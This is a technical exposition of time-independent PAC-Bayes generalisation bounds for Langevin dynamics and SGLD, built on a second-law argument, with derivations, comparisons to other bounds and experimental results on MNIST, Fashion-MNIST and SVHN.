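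Mixing can be slow even with a single weight. If a ridge of height h separates two valleys of the loss, Langevin dynamics takes time of order exp(βh) to cross it. At β = 60,000, crossing a ridge 0.001 above the valley floor takes about e⁶⁰ ≈ 10²⁶ units of time. Training for 10,000 steps of size 0.01 covers 100 units.

Later bounds hold at any training time. Li and colleagues proved one alongside their path bounds, Tyler Farghly and Patrick Rebeschini published another in 2021, and Futoshi Futami and Masahiro Fujisawa published a third in 2023. All three stay finite however long training lasts, but they contain a factor that grows exponentially with β. Harel and colleagues compared most of these results for Langevin dynamics with weight decay λ, initial weights with matching variance 1/(βλ), and a loss of at most C. Here g is the gradient norm along the run and K is the largest gradient norm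 possible anywhere.

| Bound | Long-run size, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | √(β/n) × g/√λ |
| Li and colleagues | (√β/n) × exp(4βC) × K/√λ |
| Futami and Fujisawa | √(β/n) × exp(8βC) × g/√λ |
| Harel and colleagues | √(βC/n) |

Harel and colleagues add that the bound of Farghly and Rebeschini also depends on β exponentially, and on the number of weights explicitly.

Such exponential factors usually come from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. When the reference distribution depends on the loss instead of being Gaussian, the general estimate of the inequality's constant worsens exponentially with β times the range of the loss.

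These factors make the bounds useless at any temperature where a network learns. If we set C = 1 and n = 60,000 and ignore g, K and λ, the remaining factors reach 1 at β ≈ 2.6 in Li and colleagues' bound and at β ≈ 0.7 in Futami and Fujisawa's. At β = 0.7 there is hardly any learning, because the Gibbs posterior raises the density of the best possible weights relative to the worst by a factor of at most e^0.7, or about 2.

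### Why the dynamics never move away from the Gibbs posterior

Harel and colleagues noticed that a bound holds as long as the dynamics never get further from the Gibbs posterior than they were at the start, even if they aren't close to it.

Let pₜ be the distribution of the weights at time t for a given sample, P(y | x) the probability density of moving from weights x to weights y in one step, and p∞ a stationary distribution. If two runs follow the same rule P, one starting from pₜ and the other from p∞, then the weights x before the first step and y after it have joint density pₜ(x)P(y | x) in one run and p∞(x)P(y | x) in the other. P(y | x) cancels in the ratio of these densities, so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is KL(pₜ, p∞).

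Now throw away x and look only at y. The KL divergence for the pair equals the KL divergence for y alone plus the average KL divergence for x given y. This last term is never negative, so discarding x cannot increase the divergence. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. In the run that started from pₜ, y has the distribution pₜ₊₁. In the other run it still has the distribution p∞, because p∞ is stationary. Therefore

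KL(pₜ₊₁, p∞) ≤ KL(pₜ, p∞).

Repeating this gives KL(pₜ, p∞) ≤ KL(p₀, p∞) at every later time. The same argument works for a continuous-time process observed at regular intervals.

The information theorist Thomas Cover described this result in 1994 as a general form of the second law of thermodynamics. If p∞ is uniform over M states, KL(p, p∞) equals ln M minus the entropy of p, so entropy rises as the KL falls. In training, p∞ is far from uniform, and the entropy of the weights usually falls as they concentrate on good solutions, but the KL divergence of their distribution from p∞ still cannot rise.

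### From the second law to a bound on the gap

A PAC-Bayes bound uses the KL divergence from the prior π, which doesn't depend on the data, while the second law concerns the KL divergence from p∞, which does. The link between them is the formula for the Gibbs posterior,

p∞(θ) = π(θ) exp(−βL(θ))/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(−βL) over the prior. Physicists call Z the partition function. Nobody can compute it for a realistic network, because rare weights with a very low loss dominate the average.

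Start training from the prior, so p₀ = π. At any point θ,

ln(pₜ/π) = ln(pₜ/p∞) + ln(p∞/π),

and the last term equals −βL − ln Z. Averaging over pₜ gives

KL(pₜ, π) = KL(pₜ, p∞) − β × (average of L over pₜ) − ln Z.

The second law limits the first term on the right:

KL(pₜ, p∞) ≤ KL(π, p∞) = β × (average of L over π) + ln Z.

When these two lines are combined, ln Z cancels, and what remains is

KL(pₜ, π) ≤ β × (average loss at the start − average loss at time t).

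Since the loss is never negative, the KL is at most βL₀, where L₀ is the average training loss of the randomly initialised network. With the PAC-Bayes theorem, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ over samples

average gap at time t ≤ √((βL₀ + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The general theorem of Harel and colleagues, which also covers other Markov processes, has n where it should have 2n. Their corollary for Langevin dynamics and the PAC-Bayes theorem they cite both have 2n. If the loss has no upper bound, ln(2√n/δ) has to replace ln(1/δ), which adds about 6 to βL₀ at n = 60,000.

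The bound has no term for training time, gradients or the number of weights. The architecture can affect it only through L₀, and Harel and colleagues argue that this dependence is mild. With standard initialisation, the outputs of a very wide network are approximately Gaussian with a variance that doesn't grow with the width, so L₀ stays of order 1. For classification, L₀ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes.

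In a two-class problem with nearly uniform predictions at the start, L₀ is about ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.59 at β = n and 0.19 at β = n/10. With ten classes, L₀ is about 2.3 and the corresponding bounds are 1.07 and 0.34. The main practical difference from the path bounds is that these can be computed before training starts. Harel and colleagues report bounds below 0.5 on the test error of networks trained on a few small two-class datasets.

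The bound is almost the same for true and random labels, because an untrained network does about equally badly on both. In the two-class example with β = n/10, the gap is at most 0.19 on average and the true error on random labels is 0.5, so the training error must average at least 0.31. Noise at that level prevents memorisation whatever the architecture. Path bounds use the gradients to distinguish true from random labels after training, whereas here the training error distinguishes them.

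### What the path bounds paid for

The flow equations for Langevin dynamics show why this bound doesn't grow. With u = ∇ln(pₜ/π) as before, the KL divergence and the average loss change at the rates

dKL/dt = −(average of ∇L·u) − (1/β)(average of |u|²),

d(average loss)/dt = −(average of |∇L|²) − (1/β)(average of ∇L·u).

Multiply the second line by β and add it to the first. The result is a perfect square:

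d(KL + β × average loss)/dt = −β × (average of |∇L + u/β|²) ≤ 0.

The average loss plus KL/β is, up to a constant, what physicists call the free energy, which never increases at constant temperature. So the KL can rise only if the average loss falls, and by at most β times that decrease.

The proof of Mou and colleagues replaces the term −∇L·u with (β/2)|∇L|² + |u|²/(2β), which adds a positive term for every nonzero gradient, whether or not the loss falls. Late in training, noise keeps raising the loss and the gradient keeps lowering it, with no net progress. Near a minimum, the average squared gradient norm settles at about T/β, where T is the sum of the curvatures of the loss over all directions. If the contributions of earlier gradients don't fade, the path bound on the KL then grows by T/2 per unit of time. For T = 1,000, it grows by 500 every 100 steps of size 0.01. The bound of Harel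 and colleagues doesn't grow during this phase.

It can still be far too large at the end. For the Gibbs posterior, the calculation with Z gives an exact equation:

KL(p∞, π) + KL(π, p∞) = β × (average loss under π − average loss under p∞).

The bound on KL(p∞, π) therefore exceeds the true value by exactly KL(π, p∞). In a toy model with 1,000 weights, suppose the loss is quadratic, lowest at zero and equally curved in every direction, with an average starting loss of 1 and β = 60,000. The Gibbs posterior is a Gaussian whose true KL from the prior is about 1,900, but the bound gives 59,500. With n = 60,000, the true KL limits the gap to 0.13, and the bound limits it to 0.70. The true KL in this model grows with the logarithm of β and the bound grows in proportion to β, so the bound is loosest at low temperature. Maurer and colleagues later bounded the Gibbs posterior more tightly at low temperature,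 using training errors measured at higher temperatures.

### One run, and one moment

The bound above is an average over the noise in training. For the weights from a single run, one needs a limit on ln(pₜ/π) at the point actually reached. The second law has a pointwise form that provides it. If pₜ(x) ≤ e^c p∞(x) for every x and some constant c, then the density at y one step later is the integral of pₜ(x)P(y | x) over x, which is at most e^c times the integral of p∞(x)P(y | x), or e^c p∞(y). At the start, ln(π/p∞) = βL + ln Z, so c can be β times the largest loss plus ln Z. The term ln Z cancels as before, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the run together

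gap ≤ √((βC + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where C is the largest loss that weights drawn from the initial distribution can have.

For the usual cross-entropy loss and Gaussian weights, no such C exists, because extreme weights can produce confident wrong predictions with arbitrarily large loss. Confining the weights to a box makes C finite, but C can then depend on the size of the network. The single-run guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the training loss has a modest upper limit.

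When the training error is small, the "small kl" version of the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a much tighter bound, because its right-hand side is (βL₀ + ln(2√n/δ))/n, without a square root. In the two-class example with β = n/10, a posterior with no training error would have a true error of at most 6.7%, compared with 19% from the square-root version.

The averaged bound holds at all times simultaneously, because the PAC-Bayes theorem covers every posterior at once and each pₜ is a posterior. An engineer can therefore choose t after looking at the sample, for instance from the average result of some trial runs. But stopping a particular run because its own weights look good requires a bound on the whole path, like that of Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues. Harel and colleagues point out that such a bound naturally grows with time, because a process that keeps exploring becomes increasingly likely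 to pass through bad weights at some moment.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof depends on several conditions, and some of them exclude common ways of training.

The training process must be a Markov process with a constant rule, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one and the rule for reaching it doesn't change over time. SGD with a freshly drawn batch at every step satisfies this. If SGD goes through the data in a shuffled order, the next batch depends on which examples it has already used, so the process is Markov only from one complete pass to the next. With momentum, the state must include the velocity as well as the weights.

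A changing step size does not weaken the bound in continuous-time Langevin dynamics, because it only rescales time. A changing temperature, such as the rising β that Negrea and colleagues used, requires more care. The free-energy argument can handle it in stages if the weight decay changes with β so that it still matches the prior. Each stage then adds at most its own β times the drop in average loss during that stage.

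The process must also have a stationary probability distribution whose density relative to the prior is known. For Langevin dynamics, this requires weight decay or confining the weights to a box. Harel and colleagues argue that a bound for unlimited training time probably needs some such constraint. Without one, a sufficiently flexible network trained on random labels is likely to reach high training accuracy eventually, leaving a large generalisation gap.

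The constraint has to match the initialisation. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ, the weight decay must be 1/(βσ²). If the constraint is a box, the weights must start uniformly distributed in it. A mismatch adds KL(p₀, π) to βL₀. If the starting standard deviation is half of what the weight decay implies, this adds about 0.32 per weight, or 320,000 for a million weights, which ruins the bound. Starting uniformly in a smaller box with sides half as long adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per weight. But a mismatch in a single layer adds only an amount proportional to the number of weights in that layer, so an engineer could leave a small output layer loosely regularised.

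Harel and colleagues describe the required weight decay as small and found that it had no significant effect at practical training times. But for n = β = 60,000 and a layer with 256 inputs, it is 0.0043, whereas engineers often use 0.0005 or less for image classifiers. Over 10,000 steps of size 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0043 would by itself shrink the weights by about a third. At β = n/10, the required weight decay is ten times larger. Harel and colleagues are right, however, that this constraint can't explain the small generalisation gap by itself, since networks with this weight decay can still represent very complicated functions.

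The prior can be centred on weights trained on other data instead of on zero. The network then starts from these weights plus some Gaussian noise, and the weight decay pulls towards them. The same proof holds, with L₀ now the loss of the slightly perturbed pretrained network. If L₀ is 0.1, the bound at n = β = 60,000 falls to 0.22.

The training loss must also be non-negative and have continuous second derivatives. Strictly speaking, this excludes networks with ReLU activations (functions with a kink at zero), though smoothed versions qualify. The corollary also assumes continuous time. Harel and colleagues warn that with finite steps, the errors from approximating the true stationary distribution are typically large enough to make the bound vacuous, though a Metropolis correction avoids them.

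The noise strength can vary with the loss. If a box confines the weights and the noise variance is 2(L(θ) + α)/β for some α > 0, the stationary distribution is proportional to (L(θ) + α)^(−β−1). In the bound, the average of (β + 1) ln(L/α + 1) at the start then replaces βL₀. With α = 0.01 and β = 600, the noise at zero loss is as weak as ordinary Langevin noise at β = 60,000, but the bound on the gap for a two-class problem with n = 60,000 is 0.15 instead of 0.59. However, the noise variance is about 70 times larger at the start than at zero loss, and the bound doesn't show whether a network could still learn with this noise.

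### A process that memorises on the way

The condition on the stationary distribution can't be weakened to require only that training starts and ends close to distributions that don't depend on the data. Harel and colleagues give a counterexample in which neither the initial nor the stationary distribution depends on the data, and KL(p∞, p₀) is only ln 2. Yet the gap after one step doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

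A chain of three predictors has these properties. Let the inputs be random numbers between 0 and 1, and let the correct label always be 0. Predictor A always answers 1, and predictor B always answers 0. Predictor M answers 0 on the n training inputs and 1 everywhere else, so it has zero training error and a true error of 1. The chain starts at A or B with probability 1/2 each. It moves from A to M and from M to B, and then stays at B.

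The chain depends on the data only in the middle of the run. After one step, it is at M with probability 1/2, so the average gap is 0.5 for every n. From the second step on, it is at B and the gap is zero.

The proof fails here because p∞ has no mass at A, where the chain starts half the time. KL(p₀, p∞) is therefore infinite, and the second law gives no limit on KL(p₁, p∞). The small value of KL(p∞, p₀) doesn't help, since the proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction. Choosing a separate prior for each end of the run doesn't help either. Both p₀ and p∞ are independent of the data, so each could serve as its own prior with a KL of zero, but this guarantees a small gap only at the start and end of the run.

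A Gibbs posterior with a loss of at most C rules this behaviour out at high temperature. Because the loss is at most C, p∞(A) is at least e^(−βC) π(A)/Z. Every visit to A leads to M, so a stationary distribution must give M at least as much mass as A. And because the loss is never negative, p∞(M) is at most π(M)/Z. Putting these together gives

π(M) ≥ e^(−βC) π(A).

The prior would therefore have to favour the memorising predictor before the data are known. If the n training labels are random, there are 2ⁿ ways to label the same inputs, each with its own memorising predictor, so the prior cannot give a typical one probability above 2⁻ⁿ. Unless π(A) is tiny, memorising in one step then requires βC to be at least about n ln 2. This agrees with the bound, which allows complete memorisation only when β is of order n.

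### When the stationary distribution is unknown

SGD and SGLD with ordinary step sizes can satisfy the Markov condition, but nobody has a usable formula for their stationary distributions. In *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) object to the approach of Harel and colleagues because in many applications it isn't clear whether a stationary distribution exists, and its density relative to the prior may be intractable. They instead generalise the method of Mou and colleagues to any algorithm that computes the next weights from the current weights, the sample and fresh randomness.

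That method differentiates the KL divergence with respect to time, but this derivative isn't defined for an algorithm that moves in discrete steps. Dupuis and colleagues therefore have the algorithm take its steps at random times, one per unit of time on average, so that the number of steps up to time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean t. The distribution of the weights then changes smoothly with t, even though each step is a jump.

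For the prior, they take the stationary distribution π of a reference chain that doesn't use the data. They show that

dKL/dt = Δ(t) − D(t).

The term Δ measures how much a step of the algorithm differs from a step of the reference chain. D, which mathematicians call a Dirichlet form, measures how strongly the reference chain would pull the current distribution back towards π. If D is at least γ times the KL, which is a variant of the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, the result is

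average gap at time T ≤ about √((∫₀ᵀ exp(−γ(T − t)) Δ(t) dt + ln(1/δ))/n).

This has the same form as the bound of Mou and colleagues, with Δ replacing the squared gradient norm and γ the weight decay. If Δ never exceeds Δ*, the integral never exceeds Δ*/γ, so the bound stays finite for any training time. For example, if Δ* is 1 and γ is 0.001, the KL is at most 1,000.

A good reference chain is hard to find. Its dependence on its starting point must fade quickly, so that γ is large, and it must resemble the real training without using the data, so that Δ is small. The bound of Harel and colleagues involves neither γ nor Δ, because the second law applies to the training process itself, however slowly or quickly it mixes.

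With the random clock, the bound also limits a weighted average of the gaps after different numbers of steps, rather than the gap after one particular number. At T = 10,000 most of the weight falls between 9,800 and 10,200 steps, so the difference matters little unless the gap changes abruptly. Dupuis and colleagues use the method to recover counterparts of the known bounds for SGLD, and to derive new ones for SGD and for a form of gradient descent with injected noise.

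## How much noise the bound needs

For a two-class problem with an average initial loss L₀ of about 0.69, the time-independent bound of Harel and colleagues becomes

average gap ≤ about √(0.35 β/n).

This omits the confidence term ln(1/δ)/(2n), which would change the results below by less than 0.001. The table shows the largest β that achieves each bound.

| Bound on the gap | Two classes (L₀ ≈ 0.69) | Ten classes (L₀ ≈ 2.3) |
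|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007n | 0.002n |
| 0.1 | 0.029n | 0.009n |
| 0.2 | 0.12n | 0.035n |
| 0.5 | 0.72n | 0.22n |
| 1 | 2.9n | 0.87n |

Halving the bound requires cutting β to a quarter, which quadruples the noise variance. The guaranteed test error is the training error plus the bound, so in a balanced two-class problem the guarantee is better than guessing only if β is below 0.72n.

The "small kl" version of the PAC-Bayes theorem allows somewhat less noise. For a posterior with no training error, it limits the true error to about 1 − exp(−βL₀/n). With k equally common classes and uniform initial predictions, L₀ is ln k and the limit becomes 1 − k^(−β/n). At β = n, the temperature of ordinary Bayesian sampling, this equals 1 − 1/k, the error rate of random guessing. Even this version is therefore vacuous at β = n for any number of classes, because the KL divergence can then be as large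 as n ln k, the logarithm of the number of ways to label n examples, which is enough to memorise any labelling. Maurer and colleagues point out that bounds of order √(β/n) also hold for random labels, so they are vacuous above β = n for networks that can fit any labels.

### Training at these temperatures

Harel and colleagues tested whether networks can learn with this much noise. They used SGLD to train networks on two-class problems, which they made by splitting the classes of ten-class datasets into two groups of five. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers for 60 epochs (passes through the data) at a step size of 0.01. This network has about 366,000 weights, six for every training image. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they trained a convolutional network with about 1.2 million weights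 for 80 epochs.

Each cell in the table gives the training error, the test error and the bound on the gap, all in percent. The bound holds with 99% confidence at each β separately. Covering all seven temperatures at once would replace ln 100 with ln 700, which barely changes the bound.

| β | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01n | – | – | 7.5 / 10.3 / 5.9 |
| 0.03n | 10.7 / 11.6 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 10.9 / 11.7 | 4.4 / 6.7 / 10.2 |
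| 0.15n | 5.0 / 4.9 / 23.4 | 7.7 / 8.0 / 26.1 | 2.5 / 4.5 / 22.8 |
| 0.4n | 2.8 / 3.6 / 38.1 | 6.4 / 7.2 / 42.7 | 1.8 / 3.7 / 37.2 |
| 0.7n | 2.0 / 2.8 / 50.4 | 5.7 / 6.9 / 56.5 | 1.5 / 3.6 / 49.3 |
| n | 1.6 / 2.8 / 60.3 | 5.3 / 6.8 / 67.5 | 1.2 / 3.4 / 58.9 |
| 2n | 0.9 / 2.6 / 85.3 | 4.3 / 6.7 / 95.4 | 0.9 / 3.7 / 83.3 |
| no noise | 0.0 / 2.3 / over 100 | 2.5 / 6.8 / over 100 | – |

The third number in each cell is the value the theorem gives for idealised training at the same temperature. It is not a strict guarantee, because SGLD takes finite steps and these networks use ReLU activations.

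The networks learned at every temperature in the table, which is good evidence that β doesn't have to be far above n. The guarantee (training error plus bound) is below 50% up to β = 0.4n on all three datasets, though it reaches 49% on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN at β = 0.7n, it exceeds 50% by less than one percentage point.

Harel and colleagues also derive a small-kl version of their bound, but their tables use the square-root form. Putting their training errors into the small-kl version lowers the guaranteed test error on MNIST from 41% to 33% at β = 0.4n, and from 52% to 45% at β = 0.7n. The relative improvement is largest on SVHN at low β. There, the guaranteed test error is 9.9% at β = 0.03n, compared with a measured 6.7%, and 11.0% at β = 0.01n, compared with a measured 10.3%.

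In a fourth experiment, Harel and colleagues trained a network with about 3.7 million weights on a synthetic task, using several sample sizes and training for 100 epochs at a step size of 0.05. Each input is a string of 70 bits, and the label is the parity of three of them, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The three bits are chosen at random, and the network has to discover which they are. Any one or two of them carry no information about the label, so a network that has found only part of the rule does no better than guessing on new inputs, although it can still memorise the training set.

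With β of n² or more, which is almost no noise, the network overfitted. It generalised better with β between 1.5n and 12n, where the noise improved results on new data and didn't just raise the training error. The bound doesn't account for this improvement, because it is already at least 0.72 at β = 1.5n. This is because L₀ averages at least ln 2 when the labels are balanced and the network's random outputs are symmetric. Harel and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds in several cases on this task, and these must come from lower values of β.

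### A small gap and a small test error

A network that does badly on both training and new data can have a small gap. At β = 0, for example, the weights are random draws from the prior. Their average gap is zero, and their test error in a balanced two-class problem is 50%.

On MNIST, the test error fell each time Harel and colleagues reduced the noise, from 11.6% at β = 0.03n to 2.3% with no noise, where the bound is infinite. The bound on test error was lowest, at 21%, for the noisiest network, so choosing β to minimise the bound would select the network with the highest test error.

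Noise raised the test error less on the other two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST the test error was 6.75% both at β = n and with no noise, and 7.2% at 0.4n. On SVHN it stayed between 3.4% and 3.7% from 0.4n to 2n. Even on these datasets, the bounds on test error were close to 40% or higher at the temperatures with the best test errors.

Harel and colleagues see noise as useful because it makes the training error a more reliable guide to the test error. They don't claim that more noise improves the test error. If a problem can't be learned, for example because the labels are random, noise keeps the training error high along with the test error, so the engineer isn't misled by a good fit.

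On MNIST at β = 0.15n, the bound of 0.234 implies that the training error on random labels would average at least 0.266. With the true labels, the network reached a training error of 0.05, which alone is evidence that it has found a pattern in the labels. Without noise, even a training error near zero would not be evidence of this.

The limit on memorisation weakens quickly as β rises. At β = 0.4n the training error on random labels could be as low as 0.12, and at β = 0.7n the square-root bound allows it to be zero. Harel and colleagues trained only on true labels, so their experiments don't show how close to these limits a real network would get.

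The measured gaps also give little support to the idea that temperature determines the gap in practice. The bound is proportional to √β, so it rises about eightfold between β = 0.03n and 2n. Over the same range, the measured gap roughly doubled on MNIST, from 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, and nearly tripled on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.9 to 2.4. On SVHN it rose from 2.3 to 2.9 points, with a dip to 1.9 in between, and the noisiest run, at 0.01n, also had a gap of 2.9. At β = n the bound was between 27 and 52 times the measured gap. Something other than temperature kept the gap small at both high and low temperatures, and the gap was still small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without noise.

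### Noise and weight decay rise together

The theorem requires more weight decay as β falls, so lowering β increases both the weight decay and the noise. For a layer of the MNIST network with 256 inputs, β = 0.03n = 1,800 requires a weight decay of 0.14, nearly 300 times the common setting of 0.0005. With steps of size 0.01 and no gradient or noise, this would shrink the weights by a factor of about 2.7 every 700 steps. The training error on MNIST rose from 0.9% at 2n to 10.7% at 0.03n, and the experiments don't show how much of this came from the noise and how much from the weight decay. Reducing only one of them to improve the fit would weaken the guarantee, because the theorem adds a penalty for the mismatch.

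Harel and colleagues also prove that confining the weights to a box can't replace the noise. They limit each weight in a layer to at most 1/√(number of inputs to the layer), which is about the usual initial scale. Even with this limit, ReLU networks of a fixed depth, with a number of weights proportional to m, can fit every possible labelling of some set of m points. A guarantee based only on the size of this class would therefore need more examples than weights, up to a constant factor.

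### Linear regression

Harel and colleagues calculate how much the noise raises the loss in linear regression, where the Gibbs posterior has an explicit formula. Each input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is y = x·θ* + ε, where the true weights θ* have length 1 and ε is Gaussian noise with variance v. The model has d weights, and the training loss is half the mean squared error. The initial weights have variance proportional to 1/d, as in standard initialisation.

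Because the loss is quadratic, the Gibbs posterior is Gaussian. Its centre is close to the least-squares solution. In a direction where the loss has curvature a, the weights spread around the centre with a variance of about 1/(βa), ignoring weight decay. This raises the loss by (a/2) × 1/(βa) = 1/(2β). The curvature cancels, because the weights spread further where the loss is flatter. Adding up all d directions gives

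average training loss ≈ (v/2)(1 − d/n) + d/(2β).

The first term is the training loss of the least-squares solution without any added noise. The average loss on new data is

average true loss ≈ (v/2)(n − 1)/(n − d − 1) + (d/(2β)) × n/(n − d − 1).

When n is much larger than d, the noise adds about d/(2β) to both. This does little harm if β is far above d/v, which for a fixed v means far above d. The bound on the gap is small if β is far below n. Both conditions can hold if d is far below n, and Harel and colleagues conclude that the noise needed for the bound is then compatible with good training.

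The range is narrow in practice. Take v = 1 and an initial variance of 1/d, so that L₀ = 1.5. Keeping the increase in loss to 1% requires β = 100d, and a bound of 0.1 on the gap then requires n = 75β. That is 7,500 examples per weight, whereas the MNIST network had one example for every six weights.

The argument also combines loss formulas for the squared error, which has no upper limit, with a bound that covers only errors between 0 and 1, such as the share of predictions that miss by more than a fixed amount.

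Harel and colleagues say that requiring d to be far below n is not a major restriction, because linear regression on such data needs it even without noise. This is true for their model, in which all d directions of the input matter equally. But the analysis doesn't cover the puzzling case of neural networks that do well with more weights than examples.

The MNIST experiment suggests how the analysis might extend to networks. At β = 0.4n = 24,000, adding 1/(2β) for each of the 366,000 weights would raise the loss by 7.6, about ten times the loss of the untrained network. Yet the network reached a training error of 2.8%, so the loss must be nearly flat in most directions. With weight decay α, a direction of curvature a adds a/(2β(a + α)) to the loss, which is close to zero when a is much smaller than α. For a network, then, β probably has to exceed only the number of directions in which the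 loss is steep, which depends on the data as well as on the architecture. If that number is far below n, some temperature can give both a good fit and a small bound. This is a quadratic approximation, and nobody has proved it for the networks in these experiments.

### Whether β of order n is a normal amount of noise

Harel and colleagues defend their condition on β partly by citing other theoretical results. Earlier generalisation bounds for Langevin dynamics and SGLD also need β of order n or lower. Chi Jin and colleagues use noise that does not shrink as n grows in their analysis of how noisy gradient descent escapes saddle points (flat points that are not minima). The Gibbs posterior is also known to generalise well with β of order √n.

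These comparisons show that the assumption is common among theorists, but not that networks learn well under it. With n = 60,000, √n is about 245, a seventh of the lowest β in the MNIST experiment. At that lowest β, the training error was already 10.7%.

Their other argument rests on the Bayesian practice of sampling at β of order n, which persists in recent work. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, average the gradient over the examples and scale the noise in proportion to 1/√n, which makes β proportional to n. But they choose this scaling because it preserves the target distribution, and their analysis assumes a loss with a single valley. Their experiments use a Gaussian model, so the results aren't evidence about neural networks.

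"Of order n" also leaves out the constant, which determines whether the bound is useful. The Bayesian convention sets β = n, a constant of 1, and at that value even the small-kl version of the bound is no better than guessing. Florian Wenzel and colleagues, whose 2020 paper Harel and colleagues cite for this convention, found that deep networks often predict better at β well above n.

Published tests remain small. The later experiment by Maurer and colleagues used 2,000 MNIST images and a fully connected network with 400,000 weights. It is smaller than the tests by Harel and colleagues, although it includes random labels. Larger problems with more classes would need more noise relative to n. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, uniform initial predictions give L₀ ≈ 6.9, so the square-root bound reaches 0.5 at β = 0.07n. Experiments have not yet settled whether a network can learn to distinguish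 1,000 categories at that temperature.

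## Low temperature and random labels

At low temperature, a network can fit random labels as well as true ones. The time-independent bound of Harel and colleagues is almost the same for both, so once β is large enough for the network to memorise random labels, the bound becomes vacuous for true labels too.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, used SGLD at a range of fixed inverse temperatures β to train a fully connected network on n = 50,000 MNIST images, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With random labels, the training error stayed near 0.9, the error rate of random guessing, for β below 1,000, and the network began to overfit heavily once β exceeded n. With true labels, the training error fell towards zero as β grew. The generalisation gap rose somewhat between β = 10,000 and β = 1,000,000, then fell.

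They compared these gaps with a bound that Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor published in 2013. Its prior is a Gibbs distribution that uses the true loss instead of the training loss. Nobody can compute this prior, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so the PAC-Bayes theorem allows it. For a loss between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the Gibbs posterior and this prior is at most about β²/(2n). At β = n/10, with an initial loss of 0.5, this is a tenth of the limit from Harel and colleagues. But in a two-class problem, the 2013 bound is vacuous for any labels when β is above about 1.2n, even if the training error is zero.

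### Priors chosen with the data

A prior that already lies close to good weights would make the KL divergence small, but the PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't allow anyone to choose it by looking at the sample. Entropy-SGD, which Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues proposed in 2017 as an improvement on SGD, in effect does exactly this. Instead of lowering the loss at the current weights w, it raises the "local entropy",

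F(w) = ln(average of exp(−βL(θ)) over θ from a Gaussian centred at w).

F is large when w lies in a wide region of low loss.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, noticed that F(w) is ln Z for a Gaussian prior centred at w. For any prior, the Gibbs posterior satisfies

β × (average of L over p∞) + KL(p∞, π) = −ln Z.

The left-hand side, divided by β, is the main part of a PAC-Bayes bound on the true loss, so raising F(w) lowers the bound. However, the lower value need not bound the true loss, because Entropy-SGD uses the sample to move the centre of the prior.

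Chaudhari and colleagues set the noise so low that β was between 2 million and 200 million. At such settings, Entropy-SGD and its Gibbs posterior quickly reached zero training error on random labels. With a convolutional network on two-class MNIST, Entropy-SGD overfitted random labels at β = 80,000 (1.3n) and above, but not at β = 20,000 (n/3).

Dziugaite and Roy used differential privacy to repair the argument. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior chosen by such an algorithm depends little on any single example. The "small kl" bound still holds for this prior if ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) is added to its right-hand side and the confidence term is made slightly larger.

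A single draw from a Gibbs posterior is private in this sense. If the loss lies between 0 and C, replacing one example changes L by at most C/n. It therefore changes exp(−βL) and Z each by a factor of at most e^(βC/n), which gives ε = 2βC/n. Dziugaite and Roy capped the cross-entropy loss at C = 4. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, a draw at β = 1,000 has ε = 0.16 and adds 0.014 to the bound. A draw at β = 10,000 adds 1.3, so the bound allows a true error of 73% even if the training error and the KL are both zero. The prior can therefore depend on the data only through a run at high temperature.

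Dziugaite and Roy ran SGLD at β = 1,000, centred a Gaussian prior on the resulting weights, and continued training at lower temperatures with weight decay towards that centre. On ten-class MNIST at β = 100,000, or 2n, the bound on the true error was 0.65 and the measured test error was 0.06. The new bound reached 1 at β = 300,000, while the 2013 bound was already 1 at β = 30,000.

These figures rest on the assumption that SGLD has converged, because the privacy calculation applies to exact draws from a Gibbs posterior. Dziugaite and Roy ran SGLD long after it seemed to have settled and found no violations of the bounds, but they still describe bounds obtained this way as optimistic. Their private version of Entropy-SGD, which also adds noise to the updates of w, did not fit random labels, but they report that its test error on MNIST was between 3% and 8%, five to ten times that of the best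 networks.

The bound also became loose at large β because ln Z is hard to estimate. Dziugaite and Roy estimated Z by averaging exp(−βL) over 100,000 draws from the prior. A sample of that size almost never includes the rare low-loss weights that contribute most to Z, so their estimate of the KL was far too high.

### The KL divergence as an area

Maurer and colleagues estimate ln Z from training runs at intermediate temperatures instead of from draws from the prior. Write ℓ(β) for the average training loss of weights drawn from the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β. Since Z is the average of exp(−βL) over the prior, differentiating its logarithm gives

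−d(ln Z)/dβ = (average over π of L exp(−βL))/Z = ℓ(β).

The last step holds because exp(−βL)/Z is the density of the Gibbs posterior relative to the prior. At β = 0, Z equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so

−ln Z = ∫₀^β ℓ(γ) dγ.

The KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior is −βℓ(β) − ln Z, which now becomes

KL(p∞, π) = ∫₀^β (ℓ(γ) − ℓ(β)) dγ.

On a plot of average training loss against inverse temperature, the KL divergence between the Gibbs posterior and the prior is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height, ℓ(β). The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the loss under the Gibbs posterior. For a single draw θ, the log ratio of posterior to prior is the same integral with L(θ) in place of ℓ(β).

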